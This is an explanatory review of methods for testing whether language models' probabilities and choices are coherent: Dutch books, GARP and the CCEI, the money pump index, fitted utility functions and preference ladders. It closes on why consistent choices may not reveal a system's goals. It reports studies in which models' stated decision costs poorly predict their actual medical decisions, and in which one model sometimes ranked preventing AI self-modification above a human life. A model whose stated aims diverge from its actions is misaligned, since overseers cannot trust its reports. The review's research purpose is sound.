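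The linear program can find problems that simpler checks miss. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a set of separate checks, including one that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to about 1. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a model gives each a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing. All three negation checks pass. But a trader can use the model's probabilities as prices and sell it a bet on each candidate that pays a third of a unit if that candidate wins. The trader collects 0.4 in total, pays out a third on the winner and keeps about 0.067.

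Answers can pass a consistency check without being accurate, because passing only requires that some probability measure fits them. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. However, Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends an earlier proof that for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with smaller squared errors whatever happens. For example, if a system gives a probability of 0.6 both to an event happening and to it not happening, its squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not the event occurs. Answering 0.5 to both would reduce the total to 0.50.

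The main limit on the method is the number of outcomes. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events can combine in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. Checking coherence in general is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy notes, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. Testers therefore choose events that generate few outcomes, or check small groups of events separately. Andrews and Sarkar asked about share returns in four ranges over at most four days, which gives up to 256 outcomes.

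### Choices from budgets

To test preferences, the tester gives the model an income and a list of prices, asks what it would buy, and repeats this with other prices.

Suppose the model has £10 to spend each day. On Monday, apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Tuesday's basket would have cost only £8 on Monday, so the model could have bought it then. Its Monday choice therefore reveals a preference for Monday's basket over Tuesday's. But Monday's basket would also have cost £8 on Tuesday, so its Tuesday choice reveals the opposite preference.

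The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that emerge only from a chain of choices. If an agent's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that it likes basket X at least as much as basket Y, GARP forbids it to choose Y when X would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function under which every basket can be improved by a slight change. Without that condition, a function that gave every basket the same value would explain any choices.

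Afriat's theorem also gives a set of inequalities that a computer can try to solve:

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of day t − amount spent on day t)

Here u(t) is the utility of the basket bought on day t, and λ(t), which must be positive, is the value of an extra pound on that day. In the example, the first inequality makes the utility of Tuesday's basket at least 2λ(Monday) lower than that of Monday's. The second makes the utility of Monday's basket at least 2λ(Tuesday) lower than that of Tuesday's, so no numbers satisfy both.

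A computer can check GARP directly by listing which baskets the model could have afforded on each day, filling in the chains of preferences its choices imply, and looking for a contradiction. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of choices, so 50 choices take about 125,000 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) turns this verdict into a score from 0 to 1. The tester multiplies every budget by a number e when comparing baskets. At e = 0.9, a £10 purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that cost at most £9. The CCEI is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, both comparisons count until e falls to 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. A computer can find the score to within 0.001 with ten GARP checks, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

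If a model passes the test, some utility function explains all its choices, but many others explain them equally well. Afriat's theorem implies that at least one of these functions always increases with the quantity of every good. If the model never buys oranges, for example, the test cannot show whether it assigns oranges negative value or just too little value to justify their price.

### Beliefs and preferences together

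A model could pass both tests and still bet in ways that no fixed set of beliefs would justify. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a test that covers beliefs and preferences together. The tester offers claims that each pay £1 if a particular state of the world occurs, sets their prices, and asks the model to divide a budget among them.

Suppose that in the first round a claim on rain costs 60p and a claim on dry weather costs 30p. The model has £15 and buys claims worth £20 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. In the second round the prices are swapped and the budget is £30, and the model buys claims worth £20 if it rains and £40 if it stays dry. These choices satisfy GARP, because the second purchase would have cost £24 in the first round, more than the model had.

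However, no single belief about the weather fits both choices if the model is cautious, in the usual sense that an extra pound is worth no more to it when it has more money. In the first round, it chose to receive more money if it rained than if it stayed dry, even though each pound for rain cost twice as much, so it must have thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, in the second round it must have thought dry weather at least twice as likely as rain.

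Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this reasoning. The tester lists pairs of payoffs, each with a larger and a smaller payoff. Each state and each round must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the larger payoff by the price of the smaller, then multiplies the results together. The choices pass if no such list gives a product above 1. In the example, the list pairs £20 in the rain with £10 in the dry from the first round, and £40 in the dry with £20 in the rain from the second. Both price ratios are 2, so the product is 4 and the choices fail.

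The tester can ignore the model's unknown beliefs because every state appears equally often on each side, so the probabilities cancel out. Balancing the rounds also cancels out the effect of budget size. This leaves the value of an extra pound at each larger payoff divided by its value at the smaller one, and for a cautious agent that ratio is never above 1.

A linear program can check all the possible lists at once. Fifty rounds with three states give 150 payoffs and 22,350 ordered pairs, which ordinary software can easily handle. Andrews adds a score, E, that works like the CCEI. A pair counts only if the larger payoff, multiplied by e, is still above the smaller one. In the weather example, each larger payoff is twice the smaller, so both pairs drop out at e = 0.5, and E is 0.5.

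If the choices pass, some probability measure and some cautious utility function explain them all. This is a demanding standard. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most human subjects' choices fitted some utility function but did not respond to price changes strongly enough to fit expected utility. An agent that enjoys gambling may also fail the test even though it maximises expected utility. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, describes a method by Polisson and colleagues that does not assume caution.

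The test also doesn't use the probabilities that the model states. A model could say that rain has a 50 per cent chance, always bet as if the chance were 80 per cent, and still pass. A tester could catch this by putting the model's stated probabilities into the version of the condition for known probabilities, which Echenique's survey also gives. This version divides each price by the probability of its state, and balances only the rounds.

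### Tests that almost any choices would pass

A pass is weak evidence of consistency if a model choosing at random would probably have passed too. In the fruit example, suppose the model chooses at random each day among the combinations that cost exactly £10. It violates GARP only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ apples on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ oranges on Tuesday. Each has a chance of one third, so random choices pass eight times out of nine. With ten rounds at each set of prices, they pass only about 3 per cent of the time. Extra rounds do not help if the tester changes only the income, because a model that spends its whole budget then cannot violate GARP.

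*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) recounts that the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random in a 1962 paper, and that Stephen Bronars used them in 1987 to measure a test's power, which is how often it detects violations. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this method to a GARP test of language models, using simulated subjects who each made 25 random choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices pass one of the smaller tests about 43 per cent of the time, but the strictest full test only about once in ten million. Data from real markets can be much less informative than a designed experiment. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) found that trade statistics often satisfy GARP even for groups of goods whose consumption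 has no relation to their prices.

A test that random choices nearly always fail may still miss other faults. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, imagines a consumer with two personalities, who spends 98 per cent of their money on the second of three goods in the first round and 98 per cent on the third good in the next. If the third good is cheap in the first round and the second good is cheap in the next, the CCEI is about 0.2. If the first good, rather than the second good, is cheap in the next round, the same consumer does not violate GARP. The two sets of prices differ only in how the goods are labelled, so random choosers would do equally well on both.

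Some very simple rules pass the test no matter how many budgets the tester sets. A program that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies GARP, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. A tester who suspects that a model is following such a rule can replace one of the goods with something worthless and see whether the model still buys it.

### Rewording, roles and random answers

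A model can also fail a test because of how the questions are worded. If it gives a claim a probability of 0.7 in one wording and 0.5 in another, a trader can sell half a unit of a bet on the claim at 0.7, buy half a unit at 0.5 and keep 0.1. To detect such differences, Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first and then describing it in several ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats agreement between descriptions as a precondition for coherence, because the laws of probability apply to events, not to the phrases that name them.

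Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect this fault in models that learn to predict text. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it. Three quarters of those who assert it write formally, and three quarters of those who deny it write informally. A model that has learned this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.75 after a formal question and 0.25 after an informal one. These figures correctly predict what such writers would say, but they are inconsistent as answers to a user, whose style has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency.

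Irrelevant details can matter as much as wording. Andrews and Sarkar found that incoherence rose when they added a note saying, for example, that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. When they put all fourteen questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. For their main results they asked the questions separately, because users in separate conversations would ask them that way. A score therefore depends on both the model and how it is questioned, so a tester should question the model the way people will use it.

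Testers need to make a similar judgement about random variation. A model may answer 0.6 and 0.6 for an event and its negation on one occasion, and 0.4 and 0.4 on another. The averages, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent, but a trader could have profited from either pair of answers. Averaging is appropriate if the tester wants to know whether the model has a stable tendency, but not if users will rely on single answers. In Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment, 95 per cent of answers were the same on all five attempts, so randomness explained little of the incoherence.

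Simple recording errors can be worse than any of these problems. In Dragonevskiy's first run, the label of one answer option clashed with the beginning of the Russian word for "true". This reversed some recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run.

Users and developers often ask a model to play a role, and a cautious pension adviser should not make the same choices as a venture capitalist. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within the batch. This avoids mistaking a change of role for inconsistency, but a model could then pass in every role while pursuing a different goal in each.

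### What a CCEI score means

Economists often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 per cent of one's income. Echenique objects that waste means spending more than necessary to achieve the same result, and it is unclear what that result is when no utility function fits the choices. If the result is the goods themselves, the CCEI can understate the waste. In one of Echenique's examples, a consumer buys two bundles of goods for £1 each, at different prices. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 50p and 80p, saving 70p out of £2, or 35 per cent. The CCEI is still 0.8, because it measures the smallest adjustment that breaks the cycle and so reflects only the 80p comparison.

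*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) defends the index with a more exact reading. A score of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, the agent could never have saved materially more than 20 per cent in any round while reaching the same utility. It also means that, for every utility function, the agent could have saved nearly 20 per cent in at least one round. Echenique recommends this wording, but the index is still not a good way to rank agents, because one bad round can determine the whole score. Echenique compares Alice, who follows one set of tastes in nine rounds out of ten, with Bob, who switches between two sets every round. Both score 0.8. In another example, the agent with the more unstable tastes scores higher. There is also no natural pass mark. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons".

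Echenique and two colleagues proposed an alternative in 2011, the money pump index. For each cycle of choices, it adds up how much cheaper the rejected baskets were and divides by the total spent. The result is the share of the spending that a trader could in principle extract. In the fruit example, each rejected basket was £2 cheaper, so the index is (2 + 2) / 20 = 0.2. In Echenique's example it is 0.35.

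When choices contain many cycles, researchers usually want the mean or median money pump index, but the number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the number of purchases. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) notes that computing the exact mean is NP-hard, although the largest and smallest values can be computed efficiently. Kader estimates the mean by sampling cycles at random, which took seconds on purchase records from 396 households that violated GARP.

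The two indices also treat borderline cases differently. Suppose the model makes the same purchase on Monday, but on Tuesday buys exactly 3⅓ of each fruit, a basket that costs £10 at either day's prices. These choices violate GARP, because on Monday the model turned down Tuesday's basket at the same price, and on Tuesday it turned down Monday's basket although it was £2 cheaper. But shrinking the budgets even slightly removes Monday's comparison, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is 0.1, correctly indicating a violation. If the model instead buys slightly more orange and less apple on Tuesday, that basket exceeds Monday's budget, so the contradiction disappears and the money pump index drops from 0.1 to 0.

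Andrews considers such jumps a drawback for training and prefers the CCEI. To avoid exact ties, the tester can draw prices at random from a continuous range. Echenique advises reporting several measures, because unstable tastes are a problem for the money pump index too.

### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using the scores to train models as well as to evaluate them. The developer would add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

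total loss = ordinary loss + weight × penalty

Depending on the test, the penalty is the best Dutch-book profit, 1 − CCEI, or 1 − E. In the examples above, the penalties would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A second model could search for problems that the first is likely to fail.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that the penalty may disturb training, that somebody has to choose its weight, and that the CCEI is very sensitive to how the tester designs the measurement. They instead trained a forecasting model on 40,000 simulated consumers whose choices satisfied GARP. Its errors in predicting the choices of 154 real people fell by 17 to 31 per cent, depending on how far ahead it had to predict, even though only 20 of those people satisfied GARP. But they aimed to predict other people's choices, so the result does not show whether a model trained this way would make more consistent choices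 of its own.

Dragonevskiy trained language models with a Dutch-book penalty. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the typical profit from betting on statements and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs became less accurate. Some models gave everything a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth. For any incoherent forecast there is a more accurate coherent one, but the penalty is zero for every coherent forecast, so it does not favour the accurate ones. Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts, and eight out of ten runs avoided the problem. In a model with 7 billion parameters, one run in four still reached only 51 per cent accuracy on factual questions.

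Known facts can anchor a model's beliefs in this way, but not its goals. Suppose a model divides a hospital's budget between treating patients and advertising. If it always spends 90 per cent on advertising, its choices satisfy GARP and the penalty is zero. A model that usually spends 90 per cent on treatment, but occasionally spends 90 per cent on advertising, may violate GARP and incur a penalty. Training could remove that penalty by making the second model consistently favour either treatment or advertising. Andrews warns that a coherent model's utility function could be terrible, and so proposes the penalties to supplement human feedback and other training signals, not replace them.

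## How consistent are the choices of current language models?

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo divided a series of budgets between two options. The problems concerned risky investments, payments at different dates, sharing money with another person, and food. The model's CCEI averaged at least 0.997 out of 1 in every area, higher than the averages of human subjects. The scores hardly changed when the researchers made the model's answers more random, but fell when they worded the problems differently.

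GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and even a very simple spending rule can pass a test with two goods. Avner Seror's *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) used a harder test, applying GARP to the answers that nearly 40 models gave to moral dilemmas. At least one model from each major developer answered as if it had a roughly stable utility function over moral positions.

### Utility functions fitted to pairwise choices

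Budget tests suit goods that come in quantities and have prices. To study preferences about wars, elections or being switched off, researchers usually offer a model two outcomes and ask which it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 510 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty.

Models do not always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

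P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and each has a spread of 1, the model should pick the better one about 76 per cent of the time. A computer finds the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most likely.

These functions fitted the larger models' choices well. Cycles became rarer as models scored better on a test of general knowledge, and the rankings held when the questions were translated into other languages or rephrased. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.

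A good fit was not guaranteed, because 510 outcomes form about 130,000 pairs and the function has only two adjustable numbers per outcome. But each outcome has its own numbers, so the fit provides no information about outcomes that are not on the list. A model with real values should also respond sensibly when someone makes a listed outcome slightly better or worse.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

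Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 of the same outcomes. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, then compared all seven versions, including the original, with 30 fixed statements about other matters. For example, a model that prefers a good generator to a season ticket should also prefer an excellent generator to the season ticket.

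They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and recorded how often the model chose the rung. One ladder and one statement therefore give a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes if it never falls:

p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(7)

Each model produced 3,000 curves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent passed. The highest score was 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). The lowest was 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

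When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better, higher rung about 97 per cent of the time. A model that prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to the season ticket, and the season ticket to rung 5 has cyclic preferences. Some failed curves contain no such cycle, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 also counts as a failure.

The pass mark is strict because one changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, and this can happen at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of failing, about 61 per cent of curves would pass, which is close to the average score. On a less strict measure, 77 per cent of the curves showed a statistically reliable rise from the bottom rung to the top.

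In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the first option shown would produce a win rate of exactly half at every rung and score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58 per cent of its curves rose reliably, the lowest figure. Some of its passes probably came from pairs so unequal that moving up or down the ladder made no difference to its choice.

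Some dips may also reflect unintended changes in the ladders' wording. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, and just 9 of the original 146 ladders clearly passed. Ajayi and colleagues kept ladders with inconclusive results if they passed two checks of the rungs' order.

The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for the six models that they tested both with and without reasoning.

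| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning greatly improved the results of the GPT-5.4 models. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the full-sized model did without it. Larger models did not always do better, since Mini beat the full-sized model in both columns. Outside that family, the gains from reasoning were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse. Qian and He, who measured how far answers fall short of the best available ones, also found that longer reasoning helped, but the gains shrank as it got longer.

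Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, an average of 89 per cent of curves passed on questions about life and species, but only 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom, and one for religion, where the models also did badly.

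### Choosing tasks and then doing them

In all these experiments the outcomes were imaginary. Economists trust choices more when they have real consequences for the chooser. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that standard by offering 20 language models a choice between two tasks and making each model carry out the one it picked.

One experiment used 200 questions in the style of the website Quora, in ten categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Each model chose between the questions in 900 pairs. Another experiment used 720 pairs drawn from 180 tasks in GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from different industries. To save money, the researchers cut off work on the professional tasks after 300 tokens (fragments of text), but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

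The models had clear preferences and largely shared them. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the question categories was 0.79. Nearly all the models favoured questions that the researchers had based on what models write when free to choose any subject, and most of these questions were abstract and reflective. The models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

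To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues took sets of three questions, had a model choose between the questions in each pair, and counted how often its choices formed a cycle. Two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce one a quarter of the time. More capable models produced cycles less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency on the Quora questions. The models ranged in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have surpassed.

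Part of this trend comes from models that respond to the order of the options. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by odds of about 257 to 1. Because the order was random, such a habit makes the choices nearly random too, which produces cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong habits of this kind, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks it was −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the figures for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but the professional tasks provide little evidence that stronger models have more orderly preferences, and not just a weaker habit of picking by position.

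Wang and colleagues found that consistency rises with capability, while Ajayi and colleagues found that it does not rise with size. These findings can both be right, because Wang and colleagues compared models several generations apart, while the clearest evidence on size from Ajayi and colleagues comes from three GPT-5.4 models of the same generation. Consistency can rise across a wide range of models even if it sometimes falls between models that are close together in that range.

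Some of the apparent effect of capability may be an effect of reasoning. The six most capable models in Wang and colleagues' experiment all used reasoning on at least some questions, and the six least capable did not. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning was what mattered in the GPT-5.4 family.

The two tests also detect different faults. A model that habitually chooses the first option produces cycles in one test but a flat curve in the other, which counts as a pass. The ladders require much finer distinctions, because adjacent rungs differ only slightly, whereas a question about relationships is very different from one about a broken printer. People, too, are inconsistent mostly when they choose between options of nearly equal value. A capable model could therefore rank broad kinds of task clearly and still choose inconsistently between two versions of nearly the same outcome.

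### The same choice in a different setting

A model might choose consistently when it answers standalone questions but differently when it is working on a task. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording and added irrelevant text, but they did not vary the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task for five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model was given the same choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task.

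In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries in pairs and picked which had better "vibes", a more interesting culture, a higher life expectancy and so on. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether switching from one setting to another changed the pattern of winners. The change was statistically significant in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. Even for democracy and life expectancy, which have published measures, the figure was 31 per cent. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the question had a significant effect in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the answers had one in 5 per cent, about the rate expected by chance.

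The second experiment repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. The broad rankings were similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, because every model prefers saving lives to owing money. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, most often outcomes that concerned animals, human lives or the model itself.

Exchange rates were even less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Sampling error accounts for some of that gap, since five estimates of the same rate would still differ. Some individual reversals are harder to explain this way. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. When it was writing a video script,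 it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings it did so for none.

Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether the model's preferences change between settings or only its guess about what the writer or reader wants. A human ghostwriter would also express different opinions in a Reddit post and a school essay. Either way, the model may have a coherent utility function within each setting but no single function across all of them. The usual test asks a bare question with no task. The models leaned more towards rich countries under that condition than they did on average across the settings, so the test's results describe only one setting among many.

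### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

An agent that maximises a utility function will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, at least when it gives up little by doing so. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether seven language models do this: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

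The researchers first fitted utility functions to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The functions correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to fit them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the prompts, judged which piece of work was better.

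The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. Any real difference would have to be tiny. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the models' work won 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect on their work. When it was something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work from a competition without a sponsor.

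The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, although the harmful causes were equally fictional and did make a difference. Training could also explain the result. Developers reward models for following instructions and for not assisting with harm, but have little reason to reward them for working harder for a favourite animal. Whatever the cause, a utility function that predicts 94 per cent of a model's choices between outcomes was almost no help in predicting how well the model worked towards them.

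Preferences may matter more for other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

### Gambles and prices

The independence axiom concerns gambles, so pairwise choices between guaranteed outcomes cannot test it. Tak and colleagues tested it along with the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, on small models such as Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. To test transitivity, they used one set of questions in which models compared telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death. To test independence, they compared the models' choices between two prizes with their choices between gambles on those prizes, such as a 67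 per cent chance of $30 or a 67 per cent chance of $20, with both gambles paying $10 otherwise.

The models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first. Telling them to act frightened, angry or sad lowered their scores slightly. However, the scores are a weaker measure of preferences than they seem. In the questions on continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so a model could pass by doing the arithmetic correctly, whatever its own attitude to risk. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped, which mainly detected the habit of choosing by position.

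They also tested whether the models avoid unknown odds, by having each model choose whether to bet on drawing a red ball from a known mixture or an unknown one. Most of the models nearly always chose the known mixture. But red was always the winning colour, so a model that thought red was probably the rarer colour in the unknown mixture would have made the same choices without violating Savage's axioms.

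A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence of inconsistency. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell household items such as a mug, and the highest price they would pay for them. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. A trader who sold it an item for $7.89 and bought it back for $5.17 would gain $2.72 each time. People tend to make the opposite error and ask more for what they own than they would pay for it, which makes them reluctant to trade but does not let a trader repeatedly profit from them in this way. All the models in the study would pay more for items than they would sell them for. To test whether the models took an offer to sell as a sign that the owner wanted to get rid of the item, the researchers said instead that the item was a gift and somebody else had asked to buy it. Qwen3-4B's selling price was still only $4.13.

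A shopping assistant acting for a traveller might ask a language model how much the traveller would pay for each of several flights, then use the answers as the traveller's utility function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether any utility function could fit such answers. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $500 for flight A and $420 for flight B. If both flights cost $300, A is the better offer by $80, so when asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally attractive, the model should answer that it must fall by $80.

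Ford and colleagues asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies, especially between answers to the two kinds. They averaged many answers to each question, so random variation does not explain the result. Their test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller however much they spend on the ticket. Somebody on a tight budget might reasonably not value money that way, but the assistant's designer usually makes the same assumption.

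### Probabilities, decisions and stated aims

Consistency matters for beliefs as well as preferences. Paleka and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), asked GPT-4o and other models of that period to forecast logically related events, and scored the contradictions by how much a trader could profit from them. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. A tester can therefore get some idea of a forecaster's accuracy before the outcomes are known.

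A model could also state sensible probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested for this with medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. Given a patient's details, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it stated the probability p that the patient had the condition. If it minimises expected cost, it compares three numbers:

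- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed case
- defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the probability p of the condition is 0.2, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. The expected loss is then 0.8 for diagnosing the condition and 1 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. If it rules the condition out instead, it must be using different losses or a different probability.

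The researchers estimated the costs that best explained many such decisions. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, predicted correctly. GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Minimal are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
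|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |

The models' stated aims predicted their decisions poorly. The models usually claimed to give more weight to missed cases, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. The fitted costs predicted the decisions better, though the middle column somewhat overstates the models' consistency. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferring explains without any careful weighing of risks.

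The last column shows the results when Yamin and colleagues repeated the decisions and showed each model the probability it had given earlier. GPT-5 High then acted exactly as an agent with fixed costs would. But the fitted costs changed. The models deferred less often when shown the probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The probability came from the model itself and added no information about the patient, so an agent with settled beliefs and aims would have made the same decisions as before.

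A hospital would want to set these costs itself. When the researchers stated the costs in the prompt, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but often by too little or too much. They moved away in 12.5 per cent of cases for GPT-5 High and 25 per cent for GPT-5 Minimal.

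## Do consistent choices reveal what a system's goals are?

Even if a future model had none of these faults and passed every consistency test, several very different utility functions might explain its choices equally well. This matters little to an economist predicting what a shopper will buy at slightly different prices. But someone deciding whether to trust an AI system needs to know what it will do in situations no test has covered, where those utility functions may predict different choices.

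### One policy, many rewards

Imagine a hospital corridor divided into three squares, with the nurses' station at the left end and a robot's charger at the right. At each step the robot moves left or right, and if it moves into a wall it stays where it is. We watch it for a month, and it moves right from every square.

A rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always move right", is called a policy. Working back from a policy to a reward function is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found the exact condition under which a reward function makes a policy optimal. For a policy that takes the same action in every state, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition as

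(P₁ − P)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state, and I is the identity matrix. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy's action, and P contains those for any other action. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore means that no single departure from the policy would increase this total.

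For the robot, with γ = 0.9, this reduces to two inequalities:

r(right) ≥ r(middle)

0.9 r(right) + 0.1 r(middle) ≥ r(left)

A reward of 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere satisfies both. So does a reward of 0 at the charger, −1 in the middle and −2 beside the nurses' station, which rewards the robot for avoiding nurses. A reward of 0 everywhere also works, because every policy is then optimal. If somebody moved the charger to the left end, a robot rewarded for charging would turn round, but one rewarded for avoiding nurses would not.

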